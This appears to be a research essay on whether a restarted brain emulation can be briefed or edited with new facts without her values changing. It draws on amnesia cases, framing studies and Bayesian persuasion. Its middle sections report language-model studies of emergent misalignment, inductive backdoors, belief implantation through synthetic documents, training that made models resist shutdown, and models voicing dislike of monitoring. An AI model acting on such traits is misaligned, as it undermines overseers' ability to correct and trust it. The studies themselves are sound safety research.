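Neuroscientists generally think the brain stores what a person learns largely in the strengths of the connections between neurons. One fact probably depends on many connections, each of which also helps store other things. To change what she believes about the drug, operators would have to find the right connections among trillions and work out which new strengths would mean "damages the heart" in her brain. They would also have to change whatever she had concluded from the old belief, such as her good opinion of a doctor who prescribes the drug.

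Operators could find out which connections to change by briefing a copy, saving it, and comparing its connections with those in the old snapshot. The differences would include the news, but also her grief for her father, the tedium of five weeks' reading, and any change in her values. Adding all of them to the snapshot would recreate the briefed copy. Operators could brief a hundred copies in different moods and keep only the changes they all share, but if the news itself had altered her values, every copy would share that change too.

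Language models are much easier to edit, because developers can read and change every weight and test as many versions as they like. One method, *fact editing*, locates where a model stores a single fact and overwrites it without further training. Early tests mostly checked whether the model repeated the new fact and drew simple conclusions from it. The other method, *fine-tuning*, trains the model further on new text. To make a model believe something, developers often have another model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and then train the first model on them.

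### What amnesia separates

Editing would be safer if the brain kept a person's knowledge separate from her character. Brain injuries show that it keeps some kinds of knowledge separate. Psychologists distinguish *episodic* memory, for events a person has lived through, from *semantic* memory, for general facts, including facts about oneself.

A patient known as K.C. lost all his episodic memory in a motorcycle accident in 1981 but kept most of the facts he had known before. The accident also changed his personality. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as thrill-seeking and extroverted before it, and rather tranquil and reserved afterwards. In a study published in 1993, the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to rate himself on a list of traits. His ratings matched his mother's description of his current personality, not his personality before the accident. He had somehow learned what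 he was like without remembering anything he had done since the accident.

W.J., a student, had a milder case. Five days after a head injury, she couldn't recall any events from her first six months at university, though she still knew facts about herself from that time. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996) asked her to rate her character at university and at high school. The two ratings were only weakly related, so she wasn't just describing herself as she was in high school. Three weeks later her memory had returned, and her new ratings of herself at university agreed with those she had given during the amnesia.

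Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues (2016), in *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation*, review these cases and two others. D.B. lost his episodic memory and some of his factual knowledge after a cardiac arrest. He could still describe his own character much as his daughter saw it, but his description of her no longer matched how she saw herself. K.R., who had Alzheimer's disease, described herself as her family remembered her from before the illness. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the contrast between K.R. and K.C. to semantic memory, which only K.C. could still add to.

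Juskenaite and colleagues suggest another explanation for the patients who got it right. People may be able to judge their own traits by imagining a situation and noticing what they feel inclined to do, which requires no stored description. Testing someone soon after a personality change, before they could have learned about it, would help decide between the two explanations, but Juskenaite and colleagues know of no study that has done this.

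These tests asked people to describe their character and did not measure their values. A person's knowledge that they are honest may not be what makes them honest. The cases also involve losing knowledge, so they are weak evidence about the effects of adding ten years of it. K.C.'s accident changed his personality as well as his memory, but his brain damage was so widespread that the two changes may have had separate causes.

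K.R.'s case suggests that operators shouldn't rely on asking an edited copy whether she has changed, since she might describe the person she used to be. She might also still feel like the same person. Klein (2014) argues in *Sameness and the self* that the feeling of being the same person over time doesn't rest on evidence.

### Bird names and insecure code

Experiments on language models can show how adding new information affects the rest of a system. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on outdated names for birds. The models then answered questions on other subjects as if it were the nineteenth century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a nineteenth-century persona.

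A plausible explanation is that most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, so a model that learns to write the names also becomes more likely to write like those people in other ways. Similarly, if developers trained an imitation of the woman on the vocabulary of 2040, it might also pick up the attitudes of that time, although nobody had decided to change hers.

Betley and colleagues had already found a more alarming example, which they called *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) summarises it in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. After training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in conversations that had nothing to do with code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.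 When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The model seems to have been influenced more by what the examples implied about their author's intentions than by the code itself.

The result varies considerably between models. In Nadaf's own experiments on a smaller model, the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and the supposedly harmless course version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in its original training. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. An edit that operators have tested on one snapshot of the woman may therefore not be safe for another.

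Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nadaf found a pattern of internal activity that existed before the harmful training and seems to correspond to a reckless character. Blocking it while the model trained on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was training on, when an editor would want to prevent only the misalignment.

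Researchers can also easily test for the wrong side effect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in what they did wrong.

Insecure code is obviously bad material, but training data that look ordinary can also have unexpected effects. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find 6,575 such datasets, typically with only about 150 examples each. Some made a model resist being shut down. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets identified the side effect in 63 per cent of trials, when guessing would have given 50. A leading language model did so in 86 per cent. Because Ye and colleagues went looking for these datasets,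 their number is a poor guide to how often ordinary data cause trouble. But they also cite an accidental case, in which business-skills data made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes another case, closer to the woman's situation. Chua and colleagues trained models on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then produced statements expressing sadness about being shut down, a dislike of monitoring, and a wish for lasting memory and more autonomy, none of which appeared in the training text. They remained cooperative, and the effect was smaller in two of the three models. Still, restarting a person from a saved state depends on her accepting that each copy will be discarded, and an edit that told her what she is could affect that acceptance.

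### Whether an implanted fact becomes a belief

An edit must also make the copy believe the new fact, not just be able to repeat it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this on the model Llama 3.3 70B with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent news to a wrong law of gravity. They compared fact editing, training on 40,000 invented documents per claim (mixed with as many ordinary web pages), and stating the claim in a prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions they wrote.

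One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350. A model that believed this should use the higher temperature when writing software for a smart oven, and allow for it when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The prompted and document-trained models mostly passed such tests, while the fact-edited models did poorly. The researchers then challenged the models, for example by having another model argue against a claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claims, while the document-trained models usually defended them unless they were absurd.

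Models trained on the absurd claims only half-believed them. One trained on the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An adviser who half-believed a claim about a drug might recommend the drug or warn against it depending on how somebody worded the question.

Recent news should be easier to implant, because it contradicts little that the model has learned. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise false beliefs from the model's internal activity. It detected most implanted falsehoods, but none about events after the model's training ended. This is fairly encouraging for an institution that mainly wants to add ten years of true news.

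But passing such tests doesn't prove that a new belief has replaced the old one. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on programming tests as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. The model then approved of cheating, even when other people argued against it. Next they rewarded it for cheating, which tends to make models misbehave in other ways too. If the model had come to see cheating as innocent, learning to cheat shouldn't have made the rest of its behaviour worse. Instead it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with their 0.25 to 0.36.

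Jose and Stastny did get the expected result when their documents linked cheating to particular ethical views, a connection the model hadn't made before. They conclude that this kind of training can add new associations but has trouble overriding old ones. An edit might therefore teach the woman about a new disease more reliably than it could change her mind about a drug she has trusted for years. An edited copy might also behave well during the test and then react strangely to something later. Short episodes would help, because each copy has only a day for such things to happen.

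Implanting beliefs can also damage the model's other beliefs and preferences. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on documents designed to give it unusual behaviours, such as promoting itself. Afterwards it gave Harry Potter a 55 per cent chance of being real, up from 1 per cent. The average strength of its preferences also fell from 65.3 to 33.4, on a scale where 0 means a coin toss between two options and 100 means complete certainty. Weakening preferences isn't the same as changing them, but this suggests that it may be hard to add information without affecting values.

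They reduced the damage by training an earlier version of the model, from before its developers turned it into an assistant, and adding the resulting changes to the finished model. Preference strength then fell only to 44.5. In a test with five false facts, this avoided 85 per cent of the loss, and the model learned the facts almost as well. Operators couldn't do the same with the woman, because no earlier version of her has her knowledge of the world but not yet her character.

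A simpler remedy, mixing harmless material into the training data, may sometimes be enough. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that narrowly trained models contradict themselves more when asked the same question repeatedly. Mixing in harmless material restored consistency in models trained on politically slanted economics, while changing the tone of the data made no difference.

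### Models that stop in 1913

Models trained only on old texts are the closest thing in AI to a snapshot taken long ago. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one, called TypewriterLM, on English texts published between 1700 and 1913. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events and measured how improbable the wording was under the model. The improbability began to rise for events around 1913 and stayed higher for later ones, while for a modern model it stayed roughly level.

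The better version of TypewriterLM could correctly explain and date only 6.2 per cent of the events before its cutoff, while a larger model, Talkie-1930, managed 34.5 per cent. When the researchers rewrote questions about everyday situations in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of a modern model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 66.2 to 54.0. This gives some support to the idea in "Lena" that people will have to address an old image in the language of its time.

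Even these models don't have a perfectly clean cutoff. TypewriterLM had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because its training data included later volumes of a series that started before 1913. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have leaked in and would be harder to detect than later facts. Training on old text also doesn't guarantee that a model will stay consistently in its period. In a test of how well models keep to a given date, *Chronologic* (2026) reports an average error of 12.6 years for the chat version of Talkie-1930 and 6.6 years for Kimi K3, a modern model.

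Researchers could tell a model from 1913 about the First World War and see which of its opinions change. Luo and colleagues' surprise test measures how unlikely the words are under the model, not how they affect its opinions, but they suggest studying such reactions to "future" events in later work. Researchers could also train a second copy of the model on the same news and compare the two, as a rough test of the choice between briefing the woman and editing her.

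### Telling or training

| | Information in the prompt | Information trained in |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Often better for drawing inferences | Affects more of the model's behaviour, but unevenly |
| Permanence | Gone after the episode, and weaker under challenge | Present in every later episode |
| Reversibility | Leave it out next time | Go back to the saved original |
| Side effects | Mostly end with the episode | Can affect unrelated beliefs and preferences |

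A model can be trained on a fact and still fail to draw simple inferences from it. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gives the example of a model that trains on "B's mother is A" and then can't say who A's son is. Models often handled such reversals and other inferences better when the facts were in the prompt than when they had been trained on them. Adding more varied versions of the facts to the training data narrowed the gap.

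But a prompt can leave old assumptions in place. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) told models what year it was. When asked for the year, the models gave the right one 94.6 per cent of the time. The researchers also had them continue phrases such as "In 2035 there", where the choice between "was" and "will" shows which year a model treats as the present. By that measure, the prompt succeeded only 1.7 per cent of the time.

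Training didn't solve this either. Fine-tuning on text with altered dates moved the year implied by the verbs to the target in only one of eight models. Editing the weights could shift either the implied year or the stated year, but not both together. People sometimes write last year's date on a form in January, and a copy who knows that it is 2040 might similarly still picture her niece as a child.

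Information in a prompt also comes with a visible source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that an ordinary model that goes along with a false statement in its prompt nearly always mentions where the statement came from. They trained a model on about 10,000 invented facts to treat anything in a marked part of the prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new facts, the share of answers that treated the fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9 to 86 per cent. But the model gave way to objections sooner than a model trained on the fact itself.

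Sutradhar and Roger count it as a failure when a model cites the prompt, because they want the model to believe what they tell it. But for a trusted adviser, citing the source is an advantage. If the operators tell the woman about the drug, they give her evidence rather than setting her belief, and if she remembers that they told her, she can ask to see the trials. After an edit, she might feel that she had always known about the drug, much as most people know the capital of France without remembering who told them, and she would have no particular reason to check.

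Operators can easily reverse an edit if they keep the original snapshot, since they can delete the edited one. Removing one bad change while keeping the others could be much harder. Nadaf tried three ways of editing misalignment out of the weights of models that had already learned it, but the misalignment remained.

### How far the comparison goes

An ornithologist can learn the bird names used in 1850 without starting to believe that it is 1850. A language model has learned to write like many different people, and a little training may change which of them it resembles. The woman has one character, so her brain may contain no others for new information to bring out. Reading a briefing is also a normal human activity, and people regularly read things they disagree with. The experiments on fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that briefing her would change her values.

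They apply much more directly to an imitation of her built from a language model. Such an imitation could become a worse likeness each time its developers trained it on the news, while still sounding like her.

An edited brain emulation is harder to judge. Editing would bypass the ordinary process in which the emulated person compares news with what she already believes, so her lifetime of reading safely would be little reassurance that an edit is safe. If her brain stores knowledge and values in some of the same connections, as language models seem to, editing one could disturb the other. Nobody can estimate from a language model how often that would happen or how severe it would be.

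If editing ever became possible, operators could start two copies from the same snapshot, brief one, write the same facts into the other, and ask both the same questions about right and wrong. These two copies would know the same facts, unlike an edited copy and an unbriefed one. The questions would have to cover far more than the subject of the edit, because the researchers in Ye's study did little better than chance at guessing where the side effects would appear.

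## How a briefing can steer the person's judgement

A briefed copy, unlike an edited one, knows that somebody told her the news and can doubt it, but she has little to check it against. A living adviser reads several newspapers, hears gossip, and remembers which colleagues have misled her before. A copy of the woman saved in January 2030 knows nothing about 2040 except what her operators show her. If she catches them in a lie, the next copy started from the same save won't remember it.

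*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) discusses how an institution could pursue the same goals for an extremely long time. One option is to store the goals as a mind, either a brain emulation or a newly designed AI, and restart it from the saved copy whenever a case is unclear. The restarted mind has not been changed by earlier cases, but it has to learn the facts of the present one. There may be many ways to summarise a complicated situation, and they could lead to different verdicts. Restarting the mind therefore makes its past less influential but gives more influence to whoever writes the summary.

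Resets also give the operators unlimited attempts. Suppose they want the woman to approve a plan, and each honest rewording of the briefing has an independent one in five chance of getting a yes. After ten tries, the chance of at least one yes is 89 per cent. At a thousand times human speed, ten episodes of eight hours each take less than five minutes. The operators can then truthfully announce that a copy of this trusted person has approved the plan. The simplest defence would be a complete record of her episodes kept by somebody else, because it would include the copies that refused.

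### Choosing what she hears

Operators can steer the restarted person without saying anything false. The briefing has room for about 7,000 words of world news, so they must leave out nearly everything, and they can leave out more of what hurts their case. They also choose which questions to ask her and which options to offer.

A briefing can steer the person's judgement even if she knows what the operators want and they have to report their findings honestly. The economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion*. Their example is a judge who wants only to reach the right verdict, and so convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The judge initially puts the chance of guilt at 30 per cent. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he decides which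 tests to run and which witnesses to call.

Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. The results for 100 defendants are:

| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
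|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's belief in guilt | 50% | 0% |
| Verdict | Convict | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Her values never change, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. Her belief in guilt averages 30 per cent across all cases, as the rules of probability require, but the prosecutor has arranged for it to reach exactly 50 per cent, just enough for her to convict, in as many cases as possible.

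The evidence doesn't make her right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is right about 30 guilty and 40 innocent defendants, which is also 70.

In general, if her belief starts at *p* and she acts once it reaches a higher level *t*, a prosecutor of this kind can make her act with probability *p*/*t*. A judge who required 90 per cent certainty would convict at most a third of defendants, and only a tenth of those would be innocent. So the woman could protect herself by demanding strong evidence before she approves anything drastic, though that wouldn't help against someone who wanted her to do nothing.

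Operators could also ask her for a probability instead of a verdict. The prosecutor can't change her average belief, so he would gain nothing if everyone acted in proportion to the probability she gave. But in most cases someone eventually has to make a yes-or-no decision, and the prosecutor could choose evidence to push her probability past that person's threshold.

A restarted copy is in some ways worse off than this judge, who knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that he hasn't hidden the result. The copy may not know which studies the operators left out. The prosecutor also has to know how much evidence it takes to persuade the judge, which is hard to find out about a living person. Operators could find out by trying different amounts of evidence on other copies of the same person.

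### Order, wording and feeling

The order of facts in a briefing can affect the person's judgement, even when the facts themselves are the same. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether professional training protects people from this effect. They found that the order of hypothetical cases influenced philosophers' moral judgements about as much as other people's.

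*Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, someone saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In another, someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for switching the boxcar was 3.2 when that case came first, and 4.2 when it came after a case of pushing or dropping someone in front of the boxcar. The average for pushing the hiker changed much less, from 5.5 when that case came first to 5.2 when it came second.

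The philosophers were no less affected than the others. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave both cases the same rating when switching came first, and 56 per cent when it came second. For other philosophers the figures were 42 and 52 per cent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Half of all participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering and consider other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the other half, but the order affected them just as much. The order also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion.

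Wording had an even larger effect. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. The choice is between saving 200 of them for certain and taking a one in four chance of saving everyone. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described how many would die, 79 per cent did. Among the other participants, the figures were 43 and 83 per cent.

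Some of this effect may be reasonable, because a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt that this explains their result, since experts presumably knew that the numbers were exact. It hardly matters to an institution who is right, because the wording would change the woman's answer either way.

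The results of a later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), are slightly more favourable to philosophers. It tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Overall, framing influenced both groups, and the difference in the size of the effect could be due to chance. The largest effect again came from a problem like the disease one. In another scenario, a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Laypeople agreed more that he should do it when the sentence ended with the swimmers being saved than when it ended with the fisherman being killed, while philosophers showed no significant effect. Wiegmann acknowledged in a discussion of the study that the laypeople's result would not remain significant after correcting for testing five effects.

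Most framing effects are smaller than the one in the disease problem. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people read the two wordings, their judgements differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. This estimate fell to 0.22 after allowing for journals being more likely to publish striking results. At that size, the average reader of one wording would score higher than about 59 per cent of the readers of the other, compared with 50 per cent if wording made no difference.

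Changing the wording or order of a briefing usually shifts the woman's judgement only slightly, which matters most when the decision is close. It probably wouldn't make her approve something she finds appalling, but an institution has little reason to consult her about easy decisions. If every copy reads the same briefing in the same order, the shift also goes the same way each time, so it doesn't average out over many episodes.

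It would be more worrying if the order changed her general principles, which are closer to her values than a verdict on one case. The evidence that order has this effect is mixed. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw the switching case before the pushing case later said that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a side effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw the cases in the opposite order. In 2015 the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect didn't replicate. The choice of cases did influence a different principle, about harming people face to face.

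Vivid details can affect a judgement too. In the 2015 study, participants rated pushing a person in front of the boxcar 5.3 on average, but dropping the person through a trapdoor with a lever only 4.5, though the number of deaths was the same. The difference isn't necessarily an error, because some people may think that physical contact really makes killing worse. Still, it suggests that the woman might react differently to a drug's death rate than to an account of one patient's last week.

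The operators could also tell her about her father's death just before they ask about the drug. McDonald and colleagues cite an earlier review that found bad smells and cleaning products affect moral judgements less than many psychologists claim. That is mildly reassuring about background mood, but grief is much stronger than disgust at a smell.

Imitations based on language models have similar weaknesses. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 personal disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote them without changing the underlying conflict, and four other models, all released in 2024 or 2025, judged each version. Trivial edits changed the verdict 7.5 per cent of the time, about as often as the verdict changed when a model judged the same text again. Retelling the story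 from another point of view, or without the forum's usual language, changed it 24.3 per cent of the time.

The instructions affected the verdicts even more than the story did. Two ways of setting out the instructions produced the same verdict only 67.6 per cent of the time. Attempts at persuasion sometimes backfired, and the models often blamed the narrator more when the narrator added a sentence of self-justification. Operators who wanted a particular answer from an imitation might therefore have to experiment, which is easy when they can reset it.

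According to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), nobody yet knows whether such effects are larger in models than in people. As an easy precaution, the study asks about every pair of situations in both orders. Operators could do the same with two copies of the woman, one for each order.

A briefing could also give one copy both wordings. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, participants who saw a wording after answering a problem with the opposite wording split more evenly between the gamble and the certain option than those who saw that wording first. Some may only have wanted to be consistent with their first answer, so this doesn't prove that seeing both wordings leads to better judgement.

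### False and softened briefings

Operators might tell her something untrue, as the users of the image in "Lena" do about the date. They might do it out of kindness, or just to save time. If they let her believe it is still 2030, she doesn't have to grieve for her father, and they can skip the orientation and the family news. That saves half an hour, which raises the useful share of an eight-hour episode from 75 to 81 per cent.

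But if the operators give her a false date, she will judge as if the world had not changed since then. Suppose she remembers that a large trial of the older drug was due to finish in 2032. She might sensibly advise the hospital to wait for it, although it ended eight years ago and found heart damage. The operators would notice that mistake, but they would find it much harder to notice every other place where her reasoning relied on the false date, because she may not have written down each step. Keeping up the lie also takes work, since somebody has to remove later dates from every document she reads.

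Softening the truth is less drastic. Suppose she asked, before the saved copy was made, to hear family news only at the end of the day unless it affected the task. Each restarted copy would remember that request, so she would know there might be news she hasn't heard and could ask for it, rather than believing something false.

Somebody still has to decide what affects the task. Suppose her father died of heart failure while taking the older drug. One death is weak evidence about a drug, and the news might make her judge the drug too harshly, so leaving it out could improve her advice. But she might well want to decide for herself whether the news belongs in the briefing, and the operators can't ask her about it without telling her that he died.

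Loyalty tests also require false briefings. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes testing minds in simulated crises that they can't distinguish from real ones, although it warns that some kinds of testing, like frequent resets, would raise severe ethical problems with human minds. If the woman learned before her capture that nine in ten of the crises in her briefings would be staged, every copy would remember it. A copy told of a real crisis would start out 90 per cent sure that it was a test. She might still act as if it were real, because her choice has serious consequences only if it is, or she might stop taking emergencies seriously.

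She could agree to such tests in advance, on the condition that the operators never present her answer to a false briefing as her advice. That answer only shows what she would want if the briefing were true.

### Notes that pass on a slant

Earlier copies can mislead her without meaning to. A copy that has spent the day arguing one side may write notes that favour that side. The next copy recognises the style as her own, so she has little reason to distrust the notes. KC and Budathoki warned of a similar danger in language models.

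Suppose each copy adopts 90 per cent of the slant in the notes she reads and adds one unit of her own, always in the same direction. The total slant grows towards 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10 units. If she adopted only half the slant, the total would level off at 2 units. If she adopted all of it, the total would keep growing throughout the project, and the project's conclusions would drift much as they would if the person were never reset. If the added slants were in random directions, they would partly cancel out, and at 90 per cent the total would typically reach only about 2.3 units.

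Copies can adopt less from the notes by going back to the original evidence, but that uses some of the time the notes were meant to save. Operators could have only every tenth copy do this, or occasionally give a copy the evidence without the notes and compare her conclusions with the project's.

Notes can also make one piece of evidence look like several. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a new drug is safer than the old one, so the odds are 3 to 7. She then reads a favourable report that is twice as likely to appear if the new drug is safer than if it isn't. This doubles the odds to 6 to 7, or 46 per cent. Suppose instead that she reads notes from five earlier copies, each saying that they found evidence of this strength. If she treats the notes as independent, she doubles the odds five times and becomes 93 per cent sure. But if all five copies had read the same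 report, she should be only 46 per cent sure.

A note that names its source prevents this mistake. The person could still make a subtler one by giving agreement among five copies as much weight as agreement among five people, even though copies tend to make the same errors.

### Three signs of drift

Operators need some way to tell when a briefing has changed more than the copy's knowledge. *AGI and Lock-in* gives three signs that a better-informed version of a mind may have drifted:

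- **It contradicts values that the original stated clearly.** In 2030 the woman says that nobody may experiment on patients without their consent. After the briefing, a copy approves such an experiment, and any sensible listener would see the contradiction.
- **A less-informed version rejects it on hearing a faithful summary.** A fresh copy hears a short, accurate account of what the briefed copy wants or how she reasoned. The fresh copy is confident that the briefed one has broken a rule she never wanted broken.
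- **Its judgement depends on things that shouldn't matter.** Copies reach different verdicts because they heard the arguments in a different order, and they themselves agree that the order ought to be irrelevant.

Each sign suggests a check. Less-informed copies can question better-informed ones, and a limited AI can search for accurate summaries that a less-informed copy would reject. For important decisions, the institution can start many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in different orders. Some copies can advise on how to brief the others, and all of them can compare conclusions.

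The summary test gives whoever writes the summary the same power as whoever wrote the briefing. "She wants to lock healthy people in their homes" could accurately describe someone who supports a reasonable quarantine. An AI that searches thousands of accurate summaries for the most shocking one may find something objectionable about almost any change of mind. The fresh copy can ask questions, but each answer both informs her and exposes her to whatever changed the briefed copy. *AGI and Lock-in* recognises that testers may drift in this way. If even a few remain unaffected, they can raise the alarm, and the institution can reset everyone involved.

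Dependence on order is easier to test for, but it shows only that something went wrong, not which copy is right. A copy can also drift without showing it. If the news pushes every copy in the same direction whatever the order, their verdicts will still agree. (Whether there is a real line between learning and drift is a further question.)

### Four copies and one drug

Suppose the hospital asks the woman whether to withdraw the older drug, which prevents strokes but damages some patients' hearts. The operators give four copies of her the same facts. Two copies read about the harm first and two about the benefit. In each pair, one copy sees the results as numbers of deaths and the other as numbers of survivors. Each copy then rates the case for withdrawal from 0 to 100, where a score above 50 means the hospital should withdraw it. The scores are invented.

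| Copy | Reads first | Sees results as | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harm | Deaths | 72 |
| B | Harm | Survivors | 60 |
| C | Benefit | Deaths | 48 |
| D | Benefit | Survivors | 36 |

Copies that read about the harm first average 66, and those that read about the benefit first average 42, a difference of 24 points. Changing the wording shifts the average by 12 points. If scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 10, a 24-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a 12-point difference could easily be. With 25 copies reading each briefing, the operators could measure both effects to within about four points.

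If the hospital had consulted only copy A, it would have withdrawn the drug, apparently with her firm support. Copy D would have told it to carry on. The average is 54, too close to 50 for the hospital to claim her support for either choice. Averaging isn't neutral either, because the operators choose which briefings to include.

The four copies could next read one another's briefings and discuss the question. Each should write down an answer before the discussion, or whoever speaks first may sway the rest. If they all move to about 65 and can explain why, the hospital has learned something useful. If they still disagree after reading everything, the hospital could follow the advice in *AGI and Lock-in* and choose an option that may not be the best but can't be disastrous. For example, it might stop giving the drug to patients with weak hearts while it gathers more evidence.

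Before any of this, the operators could let two other copies of the woman read the whole file and advise on the briefings. She probably knows better than a stranger what sways her unfairly. She might know, for instance, that she gives too much weight to a single vivid death. But a copy that read about the harm first may think that everyone should give such a death that much weight, so the two advisers should read the file in different orders and give their advice separately.

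Now suppose the scores had been 70, 72, 69 and 71. That would be good evidence that neither the order nor the wording mattered much. It would not show whether all four briefings had left out the same fact, such as that the replacement drug causes kidney failure. If four briefers worked independently and each had a 20 per cent chance of missing this, the chance that all four missed it would be 0.16 per cent. But if they all worked from one file with a 20 per cent chance of leaving it out, the chance would still be 20 per cent.

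The same goes for any slant in a briefed copy that all four started from, and a majority vote wouldn't remove it either.

The operators therefore need briefings from people with different interests and sources. One copy could get a briefing from a doctor who wants to keep the older drug, and another could get one from the maker of the replacement. A third might get only the question and access to the hospital's full records.

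Adding rival briefers doesn't always help, though. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) model people who try to influence a decision by choosing what to reveal. When hiding or falsifying information is costly, informants can encourage each other to reveal more. When revealing verifiable information is costly, each may reveal less because others are revealing it, and the decision-maker can end up worse off with more informants. So the hospital should pay its briefers to gather evidence and penalise them for hiding it. It should also check where they got the evidence, because if both sides rely on the manufacturer's summary of the trials, neither may know about the kidney failures.

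## Can knowledge change while values stay the same?

An institution that consults the woman in 2040 wants her to know what people have learned since 2030 but still care about the things she cared about then. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, describes a kind of mind that could learn new facts without any change in its values. It is much less clear that a human mind works that way, or that anyone could tell from outside.

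### The model in which it works

The mind in the model keeps its beliefs and its final values apart. Its beliefs are probabilities: *P*(*s*) is the chance that the world is in state *s*. Its values are numbers: *u*(*a*, *s*) measures how good the result of action *a* would be in that state. The mind works out

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) *u*(*a*, *s*)

for each action, adding up over all the states, and takes the action with the highest total. Evidence changes *P* but never *u*.

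Suppose the woman considers a stroke and a damaged heart equally bad. Per 1,000 patients, the older drug prevents 30 strokes, while its replacement prevents 20 and damages 5 hearts. The older drug damages either 5 or 25 hearts. In 2030 she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it damages 25, so she expects 7 damaged hearts on average. Then she reads about the trial that ended in 2032 and raises her estimate of that chance to 90 per cent.

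| Per 1,000 patients | Older drug | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes prevented | 30 | 20 |
| Damaged hearts she expects in 2030 | 7 | 5 |
| Net benefit in 2030 | 23 | 15 |
| Damaged hearts she expects after reading about the trial | 23 | 5 |
| Net benefit after reading about the trial | 7 | 15 |

She now recommends the replacement, but she still wants fewer patients to have strokes or damaged hearts. She supported the older drug only as a means to that goal, so her support changed with the facts.

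The model also suggests a test. Before the briefing, operators could ask her which drug she would choose if a trial had a particular result. In the model, her answer must match the choice she makes after reading about that result. If she said she would switch and then doesn't, something other than the trial has affected her. The test works only for news operators can describe to her in advance, and only if she predicts her own reaction correctly.

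### Minds that may not have two parts

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson thinks it far from obvious that values separate easily from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a "relatively small static file", which even a huge system could store easily and use everywhere.

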